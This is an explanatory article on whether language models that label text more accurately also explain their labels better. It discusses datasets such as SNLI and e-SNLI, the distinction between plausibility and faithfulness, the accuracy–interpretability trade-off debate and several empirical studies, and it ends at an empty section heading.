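# Label Accuracy and Explanation Quality in Language Models

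## What counts as a label, an explanation and a trade-off

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to predict and write text. It is often used for labelling, which means assigning a passage a category from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or picking one answer from a list. The model can also write an explanation of its label, or researchers can compute one from outside the model. Do models that label more accurately also explain better, and does making a model explainable reduce its accuracy? Answering these questions requires definite meanings for "explain" and "better".

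Label accuracy is the share of inputs to which a model assigns the correct category or answer. An output counts as correct if it matches the gold label, which human annotators supply and researchers treat as true. When some categories are rare, researchers often report macro F1, which weights all categories equally.

### One label, four explanations

Natural language inference is a standard labelling task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) includes an example with the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping." All five annotators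 chose contradiction. Suppose a model also chooses contradiction, and someone wants to know why.

An extractive rationale consists of words or sentences taken from the input, here perhaps "inspects" and "sleeping". Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, call these "highlights" and report that a highlight is usually required to be short and to support the prediction by itself. Some researchers also want it to include all the supporting evidence. In a select-then-predict model, the first part picks the words and the second part sees only those, so it would have to label this pair from "inspects" and "sleeping" alone.

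Post hoc attribution works on a model that has finished training. It gives each input word a score for how much that word contributed to the prediction. The simplest method is to delete a word, run the model again and see how far its confidence falls. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of word *xᵢ* in input *x* as

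*g*(*xᵢ* | *x*) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ)

where *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to its original label *y*, and *x*₋ᵢ is the input without that word. Say the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 on the full pair, 0.40 without "sleeping" and 0.94 without "uniform" (the numbers are invented). Then "sleeping" scores 0.55 and "uniform" 0.01. Keeping only the top-scoring words turns the scores into an extractive rationale.

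A free-text explanation is one the model writes in its own words, such as "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake, so he is not sleeping." It can add a fact that neither of the sentences being compared contains, here that inspecting something requires being awake. When one model produces both the label and the free-text explanation, researchers call this self-rationalization. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that predict first and then explain, those that explain first and infer the label from the explanation, and those that learn to produce both together. Even when the explanation comes first, it may not determine the label. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, give the example "A woman is a person". If the premise is "A woman is in the park", that sentence correctly explains both why "A person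 is in the park" follows and why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. For the uniform pair, the model might write that the man in the premise is examining a uniform, that he must be awake to do so, and that the hypothesis has him asleep, so both cannot be true and the label is contradiction. This looks like a longer free-text explanation, but Sun notes that researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) obtained such steps from large off-the-shelf models through prompting alone, whereas earlier work had trained models on explanations that people wrote or programs generated.

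### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between the plausibility and faithfulness of an explanation, which readers tend to want together. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer. An explanation can have either without the other, as the example of the sleeping man shows.

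Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that certain words in a hypothesis predict its label. For example, "sleeping" predicts contradiction, because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had to invent false captions for photographs, and sleeping contradicts nearly any activity in a photograph. A model could learn only this shortcut and output "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping". If it were also trained to imitate human explanations, it might print "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake, so he is not sleeping" alongside the label. This explanation is plausible, since any reader would accept it, but it is unfaithful, since the model doesn't use the premise. If the premise were changed to "A man naps on a bench", the model would still output "contradiction".

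If the same model instead printed "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'", the explanation would accurately describe how the model chose its label, but it would not persuade anyone that the label is correct.

Feng and colleagues took natural language inference pairs and repeatedly deleted the least important word of the hypothesis for as long as the model's label stayed the same. One premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The hypothesis, "Two man is dancing on the street", was reduced to the single word "dancing", and the model still output contradiction, though the probability fell from 0.977 to 0.706. As a rationale, "dancing" passes one test of faithfulness, because it is enough to preserve the label. It makes no sense to a person, since the people in the premise are dancing too. Even its faithfulness is uncertain, because a word that preserves the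 label on its own need not be the word that mattered most in the full sentence.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They hold that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need one. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a search for strictly faithful ones will therefore fail.

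The two properties therefore need different measurements. For plausibility, researchers ask people for ratings, or they compute the overlap with a gold rationale, the words that human annotators marked as the reason for the label. For the faithfulness of extractive rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two deletion tests:

- comprehensiveness = *p*(full input) − *p*(input without the rationale)
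- sufficiency = *p*(full input) − *p*(rationale alone)

Here *p* is the probability of the model's original label. If deleting "inspects" and "sleeping" lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.35, comprehensiveness is 0.60 (higher is better). If those two words alone still give 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05 (lower is better). Both tests are imperfect because, as Sun points out, deleting words can produce inputs unlike the model's usual ones, so a drop in confidence may partly reflect the strangeness of the text.

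This kind of test does not work on free-text explanations. Sun describes a common substitute, which is to insert a word into the input that changes the model's label and check whether the new explanation mentions that word.

Simulatability is how well an observer who is given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures it while controlling for label leakage, where an explanation reveals the label by restating it. A model is interpretable by design when its builders restrict its computation to parts that people can read, though Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any claim that a model is interpretable in this way needs to be tested.

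### Where the human explanations come from

Most of the evidence comes from a few collections of labelled text. The sleeping man example is from one of them, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers photo captions and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs of captions and sentences. For about a tenth of the pairs, they collected four more votes on the label, and a pair received a gold label if at least three of the five votes agreed.

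e-SNLI adds human explanations to SNLI. The workers of Camburu and colleagues saw the gold label, highlighted the words they thought essential to it, and then wrote an explanation using those words. There is one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The highlighting rules differed by label. Workers had to mark a word in both sentences for a contradiction, and could mark words only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair. So part of what a gold rationale records is the instructions.

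*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has 12,247 multiple-choice questions with five answer choices each. Crowd workers wrote the questions from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts, so that answering them takes background knowledge rather than finding the answer in an accompanying passage.

CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) adds human explanations to CommonsenseQA. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) showed workers each question with its correct answer and had them highlight words and write a short free-text explanation. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Version 1.0 covers an earlier release of the questions with three answer choices each,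 and version 1.11 covers the harder release with five.

ERASER, by DeYoung and colleagues, puts seven datasets with human-marked rationales into one format. Two of them are e-SNLI and CoS-E, from which it keeps only the highlights. The other five contain film reviews to label as positive or negative, claims to check against source texts (FEVER), yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), questions whose answers depend on several sentences (MultiRC), and reports of clinical trials (Evidence Inference). The labels for the trial reports record whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. Average input length ranges from 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) in e-SNLI to 4,761 in the trial reports, so picking out the evidence is a very different task in those two datasets.

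Human explanations are less definitive than the term "gold" suggests. Annotators can settle a disputed label by majority vote, but two people may explain the same label in quite different words and both be right, as *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) observes. A model's explanation is therefore not necessarily bad because it differs from the reference.

### Three claims about accuracy and explanation

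People who discuss whether accuracy and explanation go together may have any of these in mind:

(a) Across models, higher accuracy goes with better explanations.

(b) Within one model, the inputs it labels correctly get better explanations than the inputs it labels wrongly.

(c) Requiring a model to be explainable lowers its accuracy.

Testing the three claims requires different comparisons. Claim (a) requires an accuracy figure and an explanation score for each of many models. Claim (b) requires only one model, with its inputs sorted by whether the model labels them correctly. Claim (c) requires two versions of the same model, one built with the requirement and one without.

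Claim (b) can hold even when explanations reveal nothing about how a system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its explanations look better on correctly labelled inputs, and they even help users, who learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation. Here (b) is true of the explanations' plausibility but empty as a claim about their faithfulness.

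The scoring method can also make claim (a) seem true. Graders can hardly mark an explanation correct when it defends a wrong label, so Camburu and colleagues counted correct explanations only among the correctly labelled pairs. If a grader instead counts all pairs and gives zero wherever the label is wrong, label accuracy affects the explanation score. For example, two models might each explain 60% of their correct labels well, but one has 90% label accuracy and the other 70%. They would score 54% and 42%, so the more accurate model would seem to explain better, even though the difference comes entirely from label accuracy.

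Claim (c) applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) points out that extracting a rationale after training cannot affect a model's task performance, because the model doesn't change. Requiring explanations can lower performance only if it changes the model itself, for instance by adding training objectives or by hiding some of the input from the part of the model that makes the prediction.

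Claims (a) and (c) can both be true of the same models, even though they sound like opposites. The figures below are invented and describe a small and a large model, each in an ordinary version and a version with extra training to explain its labels. The quality score runs from 0 to 100 and does not include label accuracy.

| Model | Label accuracy | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 80% | 40 |
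| Small, trained to explain | 77% | 45 |
| Large, ordinary | 92% | 70 |
| Large, trained to explain | 89% | 75 |

Across all four models, accuracy and explanation quality rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92, so (a) is true. Training a model to explain lowers its accuracy by three points at either size, so (c) is also true. Size drives the correlation, while the trade-off, where gaining on one measure means losing on the other, appears only between models of the same size. The two large models form the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and explanation quality. Choosing between them means giving up some of one or the other, but someone using a small model can improve both by switching to a large one.

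The table provides no evidence about (b) because its scores are averages over inputs. A model with an average of 70 might explain its right and wrong labels equally well or very unequally.

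## The argument that accurate text models are harder to explain

Claim (c), that making a model explainable lowers its accuracy, usually rests on a short argument:

1. Labelling language accurately takes a complex model.
2. People cannot follow how a complex model arrives at its answer.
3. Anyone who wants accuracy must therefore give up some understanding.

A small example supports premise 1. Take a model that gives every word a fixed weight, adds the weights of the words in a review to a constant, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Anyone can read this model, because it is just a list of words with numbers beside them. But it cannot correctly label all four of the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Write *c* for the constant and *g*, *b* and *n* for the weights of "good", "bad" and "not". The correct labels require

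- *c* + *g* > 0 and *c* + *n* + *b* > 0 for the two positive phrases
- *c* + *b* < 0 and *c* + *n* + *g* < 0 for the two negative phrases

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives 2*c* + *g* + *b* + *n* > 0, but adding the second pair gives 2*c* + *g* + *b* + *n* < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. A neural network can label all four phrases correctly because it passes its input through several layers of sums with non-linear steps in between, but nobody can tell how it does this by reading its weights.

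The simple model can label all four phrases correctly and stay readable if "not good" and "not bad" get their own weights. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs, and the words that affect each other's meaning are often far apart in a sentence. Premise 1 therefore depends on how accurate such repairs can make the model before its list of weights is too long to read, and only experiments can settle that.

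### The Occam dilemma

The best-known version of the argument is about statistical prediction in general rather than language. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, compared two ways of predicting a category from a set of variables. A decision tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions and outputs the category at the end of the branch. A random forest combines 50 or 100 trees, each built with some randomness, and outputs the category that the most trees predict. Breiman once showed a large tree of the causes of court delays to a group of Colorado judges, and one of them immediately recognised a slow district in it, which nobody could do from the combined predictions of 100 trees. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

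The prediction grades came from error rates on ten datasets, none of which consisted of sentences. Moving from a single tree to a forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on printed letters and from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes records. Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better, and concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

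DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later turned the idea into a chart, which Gunning (2016) used in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to present a new research programme to possible bidders. The chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning (neural networks of many layers) at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. The slide marks explainability as "notional", meaning nobody had measured it. The programme aimed to find techniques that were more explainable and still performed well, so DARPA didn't regard the trade-off as fixed.

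### The case against a necessary trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin objects that DARPA's chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. Drawing it from real results would probably mean comparing a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network, which would not be a fair test of interpretable models.

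Rudin also gives counterexamples. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. The most accurate models the team found were small and readable. In criminal justice, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

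These examples come mostly from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of prior offences. Rudin makes the claim chiefly for such data. With a passage of text, someone has to construct those columns first.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that whether a trade-off should appear depends on whether the problem is noisy. In a noisy problem, the same input can have different answers, as when two days with the same weather readings have different ozone levels. In a non-noisy problem, the input determines the answer, as a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, which leads their builders to choose simpler ones, and it leaves many models about equally good. Rudin therefore expects no trade-off in noisy problems, provided that "simple" models include more than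 linear formulas and the trees of Breiman's day. The standard tree algorithm of that time chose the questions in each tree by rules of thumb, so its error rates do not show how well the best readable tree would have done.

The error rates from 2001 fit this account only partly. On the diabetes dataset, even the forest got about a quarter of cases wrong, and it barely beat the tree. On identifying types of glass, the forest's error was nearly as high, at 22.0%, but it clearly beat the tree, whose error was 30.4%. The high error on glass may not be due to noise, however, since the dataset had only 214 samples and both methods might have improved with more.

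For language, the 2025 article supports the trade-off argument more than it weakens it. Rudin classes language with vision as non-noisy and says that very complex neural networks dominate both. This removes the main reason to expect a readable model to match them, though it doesn't prove that none could. Some text problems are noisier than others, however. A film review leaves little doubt about whether its author liked the film, while a patient's survival is hard to predict from a hospital admission note. If noise is what matters, a readable model should come closer to a complex model's accuracy on admission notes than on film reviews.

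### What a restriction can cost

Part of the trade-off argument is a matter of logic. Let *F* be all the models under consideration, *S* the readable ones among them, and *L*(*f*) the error of model *f* on the training data. Then

min *L*(*f*) over *S* ≥ min *L*(*f*) over *F*

because the best model in *S* is also in *F*. Restricting the choice can never improve the best achievable score on the same objective. The difference between the two sides is the price of readability, and nothing in the inequality prevents it from being zero.

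Instead of excluding unreadable models, a builder can charge for size. Rudin writes the objective for models made of logical rules as

minimise (share of training examples misclassified) + λ × size

where size might be the number of leaves (end points) of a tree. Setting λ to 0.01 means accepting one more percentage point of training error for each leaf removed. Suppose a tree with 5 leaves misclassifies 12% of the examples and one with 20 leaves misclassifies 8%. Their totals are 0.17 and 0.28, so the small tree wins and the builder gives up four points of training accuracy. With λ at 0.001 the totals are 0.125 and 0.100, and the large tree wins.

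The inequality concerns the best possible score on the training data, but users care about new inputs. A larger set of models offers more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. If a simple model has an error rate of 10% on the training data and 12% on new inputs, and a complex one has 2% and 15%, the inequality holds but the simple model is the better choice. The inequality also assumes that the builder finds the best model in each set, which may take more computing time than is available.

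Even on the training data, the price may be tiny. Breiman pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and that many of the resulting formulas usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

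*R*(θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }

where *f*\* is the model with the lowest training error and θ is the extra error that the builder will tolerate. If even one readable model belongs to *R*(θ), the price of readability on the training data is at most θ. With θ at 0.01, that is one percentage point.

It is an open question whether the Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly the best accuracy, includes a readable one. Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably does. To prove this, Semenova and colleagues have to assume that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. That assumption fails for models that weight each word separately when "not" reverses the meaning of the next word, so a text problem can have many good models without any of them being a list of word weights. On all 52 datasets that Semenova and colleagues tested, training error fell at first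 as the models became more complex and then hardly changed, while good models became a smaller share of all the models available.

*F* is usually far too large to search directly for good models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) instead recommends running several very different algorithms on the same data, which takes less computation. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a model that is both accurate and readable is more likely to succeed.

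Post hoc attribution avoids the inequality because it does not change the model. Premise 2 still holds, however, and the explanation may be unfaithful to the model. Rudin argues that some unfaithfulness is unavoidable, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. An approximation might even use race to predict re-arrest when the original model uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

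This argument is effective against explanations meant to replace the whole model, but weaker against narrower statements. For example, "Deleting the word 'sleeping' lowers the probability of contradiction by 0.55" can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands. It would be a mistake to read that statement as a full account of how the model chose the label.

### A test on hospital notes

In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) tried to measure both performance and explainability on text. They used models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, based on notes edited to resemble admission notes. A readable model should have a good chance of performing well on this kind of noisy text problem.

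They measured performance by AUC, which differs from label accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. It is multiplied by 100 here, so random guessing scores 50.

| Model | How it predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BigBird | neural language model for long texts | 83.59 |
| Logistic regression | one weight per term | 81.07 |
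| Random forest | vote of many trees | 79.30 |
| Explainable boosting machine | one learned curve per term, added up | 76.50 |
| Boosted rules | 50 short rules about single terms | 73.49 |
| Optimal decision tree | one tree, from a search for the best possible | 51.02 |

BigBird, the most complex model, did best, as the trade-off argument predicts, but it beat logistic regression by only 2.52 points. Logistic regression is essentially the list of word weights that failed on "not bad", yet it came within 0.06 points of an earlier benchmark result for BERT, a widely used neural language model. Perhaps single terms such as "intubated" carry much of the information in these notes. BigBird is far weaker than the language models of 2026, so the size of its lead is only of historical interest.

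Below the top of the ranking, more complex models did not always perform better. The random forest, graded F for interpretability, scored lower than logistic regression. So did the explainable boosting machine, although its curves can approximate any straight line and so can closely match any logistic regression model. Its best possible training score should therefore have been about as good or better, but it finished 4.57 points behind on the test notes, so its greater flexibility did not help here.

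The tree's score of 51.02 is weak evidence about decision trees in general. The search algorithm, DL8.5, can find the best possible tree of a given size if it has enough time, but on these notes it reached its one-hour limit and returned a tree barely better than guessing and worse than one built by the quick methods of the 1980s. Naylor and colleagues could not get three other methods for readable trees and rule lists to finish at all. One of them was CORELS, which had found the three re-arrest rules in under a minute. Readable models are thus harder to build for text partly because of the computation involved, since each term in the vocabulary adds another possible question or rule to the search.

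### Infidelity and local Lipschitz

Naylor and colleagues then scored the explanations of four of the models with two measures, infidelity and local Lipschitz. Lower is better on both.

Infidelity tests whether an explanation predicts how the model's output changes when someone disturbs the input. Write *f*(*x*) for the output on input *x*, *e*(*x*) for the explanation, a list with one number per input feature, and *I* for some random noise. Then

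infidelity = average of [ *I* · *e*(*x*) − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The first term is the change that the explanation implies, and the second is the change that occurs. They averaged over a sample of 100 documents.

Local Lipschitz measures how much the explanation itself changes between similar inputs:

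local Lipschitz = maximum of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖ over inputs *x*′ close to *x*

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. To produce similar inputs, they gave each token a 10% chance of being swapped for one of its ten nearest neighbours in meaning. They used 35 documents, each with 15 altered versions, and kept the largest ratio for each document.

The explanations came from several methods. LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input. SHAP averages each term's effect over many combinations of the other terms. Saliency and integrated gradients both use the sensitivity of a neural network's output to small changes in its input. For logistic regression and the boosting machine, an exact explanation can also be read directly from the model.

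| Model (AUC) | Explanation | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird (83.59) | integrated gradients | 0.0344 | 21.50 |
| BigBird (83.59) | saliency | 0.0643 | 32.83 |
| Logistic regression (81.07) | exact | 0.00192 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression (81.07) | LIME | 0.00195 | 1.08 |
| Logistic regression (81.07) | SHAP | 0.00184 | 0.41 |
| Random forest (79.30) | SHAP | 0.00061 | 0.11 |
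| Boosting machine (76.50) | exact | 0.00359 | 2.10 |
| Boosting machine (76.50) | LIME | 0.00348 | 0.67 |
| Boosting machine (76.50) | SHAP | 0.00333 | 0.40 |

BigBird has the highest AUC and by far the worst scores on both explanation measures, but the table does not show a consistent trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality. The boosting machine has the lowest AUC and worse infidelity than either logistic regression or the forest. With SHAP explanations, the forest beats the boosting machine on AUC and both explanation measures, which leaves BigBird, logistic regression and the forest on the Pareto front.

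The forest's success is grounds for suspicion, because it is the model Breiman gave a failing grade for interpretability. The two measures assess SHAP values, which can score well even if nobody can follow how the forest works.

The exact explanations give a stronger reason to doubt infidelity as a measure of faithfulness. They are correct by construction, so a good measure should rank them first. On infidelity, they fall between SHAP and LIME for logistic regression and come last for the boosting machine, a result Naylor and colleagues call counterintuitive. In the one logistic regression example that they show in detail, only two of LIME's top terms were among the true ones, while SHAP's list was almost entirely right. Yet the infidelity scores of LIME and the exact explanation differ by only 0.00003.

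For a purely linear model, the exact explanation should have zero infidelity. If *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *c*, then *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) = *w* · *I*, so an explanation that lists the weights *w* predicts every change perfectly. A score above zero suggests a mismatch of units. For instance, the explanation may have listed each weight multiplied by the term's value in the document, or the output may have been a probability, which does not change linearly.

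Local Lipschitz has a different weakness. An explanation that never changes would get a perfect score of zero. If a model behaves differently on two similar notes, a faithful explanation must also differ between them, which worsens its score. The exact explanations rank last on this measure for both models.

Comparing BigBird with the other models is harder still. The simpler models receive a document as a list of term frequencies, adjusted for how common each term is, while BigBird receives a sequence of token embeddings (lists of numbers representing tokens). For infidelity, Naylor and colleagues added random noise to each model's representation in proportion to its scale, so the noise differed between models. For local Lipschitz, the word swaps were comparable, but the distances in the formula still depend on the representation. Multiplying all the input numbers by ten while leaving the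 explanation unchanged would cut the score to a tenth. The table has no LIME or SHAP scores for BigBird, so its explanations also came from different methods. The gap between BigBird's score of 21.50 and logistic regression's 0.41 could therefore reflect the model, the attribution method or the units.

The experiment's AUC figures are sounder than its evidence about explanation quality. On this task in 2021, the best readable model scored about two and a half points lower than the best neural one. It is unclear how much better its explanations were, beyond the fact that people can read the weights of a logistic regression.

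### What researchers and practitioners report

Researchers still disagree about whether accurate models are generally harder to explain. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp that sees accuracy and explainability as inversely related and another that finds that they rarely conflict in practice. The trade-off has not been the field's most common concern, though. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys. Five listed the trade-off as a challenge, while 23 listed the need for more formal definitions and measures.

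*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners and academic researchers, held between December 2023 and September 2024. A common complaint was the trade-off between performance and explainability, and interviewees said that models explainable by design often performed worse. They minded this less in low-stakes uses, where performance comes first, than in medicine and law, where they need both. The study doesn't count how many interviewees had seen a drop in performance or measure its size, so it is evidence only of what practitioners experience and expect.

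All 15 interviewees used methods such as LIME or SHAP, which explain a finished model, and only one mentioned using decision trees as readable text classifiers. In effect, they kept the accurate model and accepted the risk of an unfaithful explanation, although faithfulness and simplicity were the two properties they valued most. Eleven said the methods they used did not meet their needs. The interviewees also found these methods impractical for large language models because of the models' size and complexity.

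## Whether more accurate models write more plausible explanations

Tests of claim (a), that more accurate models explain better, often score the plausibility of explanations the models write themselves. The results depend heavily on whether that score already includes label accuracy.

### How researchers score plausibility

The most direct way to measure plausibility is to ask people. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers an input, its label and an explanation, and asked whether the explanation justified the answer. Each explanation's score is the average of three workers' answers, with "yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Workers can disagree a great deal. On questions about everyday knowledge, their agreement about one model's explanations was only 0.12, where 0 is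 chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Workers can also give an explanation a high rating for merely restating the label.

A cheaper method compares the model's explanation with a human one. For extractive rationales, researchers count shared words. If annotators marked "inspects" and "sleeping" and the model marks "man" and "sleeping", then half of the model's words are right (precision) and half of the annotators' words are found (recall). F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is also one half. For free-text explanations, Marasović and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word embeddings. They chose it because an earlier study of ten automatic measures found that it correlated best with human judgements, though still weakly.

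Researchers can also train a model to predict how people would judge an explanation. The Acceptability score, one such measure, comes from *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021). GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, wrote five explanations for each of about 1,250 inputs from SNLI and another 1,250 or so from CommonsenseQA. Three crowd workers judged whether each explanation was acceptable. The researchers then trained models to predict these judgements from the input, the gold label and the explanation. The score is the predicted probability that the explanation is acceptable. It needs no human-written explanation for comparison, so it works on datasets that have none.

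The score partly depends on style. Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained a version that was given only the explanation, without the input or the label. When picking the best of five SNLI explanations, the full version chose one that all three workers accepted in 38.7% of cases, compared with 30.9% for the explanation-only version and 14.7% for random choice. The explanation-only version therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full version's improvement over chance.

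General-purpose language models can also rate explanations. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's ratings of 300 human-written explanations with those of trained raters and found correlations between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the dataset and the quality rated. Finer scales reduced the agreement. For the informativeness of e-SNLI explanations, the F1 between ChatGPT's ratings and the human ones was 0.88 on a two-point scale and 0.64 on a three-point scale.

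### A test on 19 unfamiliar datasets

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, fine-tuned 704 models to write a label and a free-text explanation, then tested them on datasets unlike the fine-tuning data. They started from T5-Large and the larger OLMo-7B, whose developers had disclosed the training data. This let them leave out test datasets that T5 had already trained on.

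Yang and colleagues trained each model on either e-SNLI, with its human explanations, or e-FEVER, which pairs factual claims and evidence with explanations written by GPT-3. They first removed about 14% of the e-FEVER training examples because the explanations were faulty. They trained on between 1 and 128 examples per label, chosen in five ways, or on a whole collection.

The 19 test datasets cover three tasks. Nine are for natural language inference, six are for judging whether evidence supports a claim, and four are for judging whether a machine-written summary contains anything that the source article does not support. All three tasks involve deciding whether one text follows from another, so the same model can attempt them all. Yang and colleagues scored the explanations with an 11-billion-parameter version of the Acceptability scorer.

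Yang and colleagues then plotted a large subset of the models by average macro F1 and average Acceptability over the 19 datasets. Models with higher Acceptability usually had higher F1. They conclude that models that label more accurately tend to explain better, and offer this as a new perspective on the supposed trade-off.

The pattern is less clear among the four models that they report in detail. Each cell below gives macro F1 and then Acceptability, both multiplied by 100.

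| Model and training data | Inference | Fact-checking | Summaries | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all of e-SNLI | 58.4 / 44.4 | 55.6 / 28.9 | 52.8 / 19.6 | 56.3 / 34.3 |
| T5, all of e-FEVER | 55.7 / 18.5 | 58.4 / 17.7 | 57.1 / 22.4 | 56.9 / 19.1 |
| OLMo, 128 per label from e-SNLI | 55.0 / 38.6 | 55.2 / 26.2 | 58.3 / 17.9 | 55.7 / 30.3 |
| OLMo, 128 per label from e-FEVER | 61.0 / 36.6 | 64.2 / 27.6 | 66.8 / 22.1 | 63.2 / 30.7 |

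OLMo trained on e-FEVER and T5 trained on all of e-SNLI make up the Pareto front. OLMo has the highest F1 of all the models plotted, and T5 has the highest Acceptability. OLMo's F1 is 6.9 points higher than T5's, but its Acceptability is 3.6 points lower. The best models therefore show a small trade-off, although Acceptability generally rises with F1.

The two T5 models are a stronger counterexample. Their F1 scores differ by only 0.6 points, but their Acceptability scores differ by 15.2. On SICK, a dataset of short sentence pairs, the e-FEVER model has a much higher F1 than the other (78.8 against 58.5) but much lower Acceptability (18.5 against 53.0).

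The training explanations probably account for much of this difference. A fine-tuned model imitates the explanations it was trained on, and in samples of the training data, e-SNLI's explanations average 0.671 on the Acceptability score while e-FEVER's average only 0.394. The scorer was also trained partly on SNLI examples, so it may favour models trained on e-SNLI, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

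The averages by task do not consistently support the trend either. For OLMo trained on e-FEVER, F1 rises from inference to fact-checking to summaries, while Acceptability falls at each step. The F1 figures are not strictly comparable between tasks, because the summary datasets have two labels and many of the others have three, so a guess is more likely to be right on summaries. Acceptability may fall because the texts are longer. The premises in the inference datasets average between 9 and 48 words, while the summarized articles average between 318 and 644.

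Yang and colleagues also tested claim (b), that a model explains its correct labels better than its wrong ones. For the best e-SNLI model and the best e-FEVER model, they grouped the outputs into bands by Acceptability and calculated the label accuracy in each band. Accuracy rose with Acceptability for both models, mainly in the bands below 0.6.

### How the gold label enters the score

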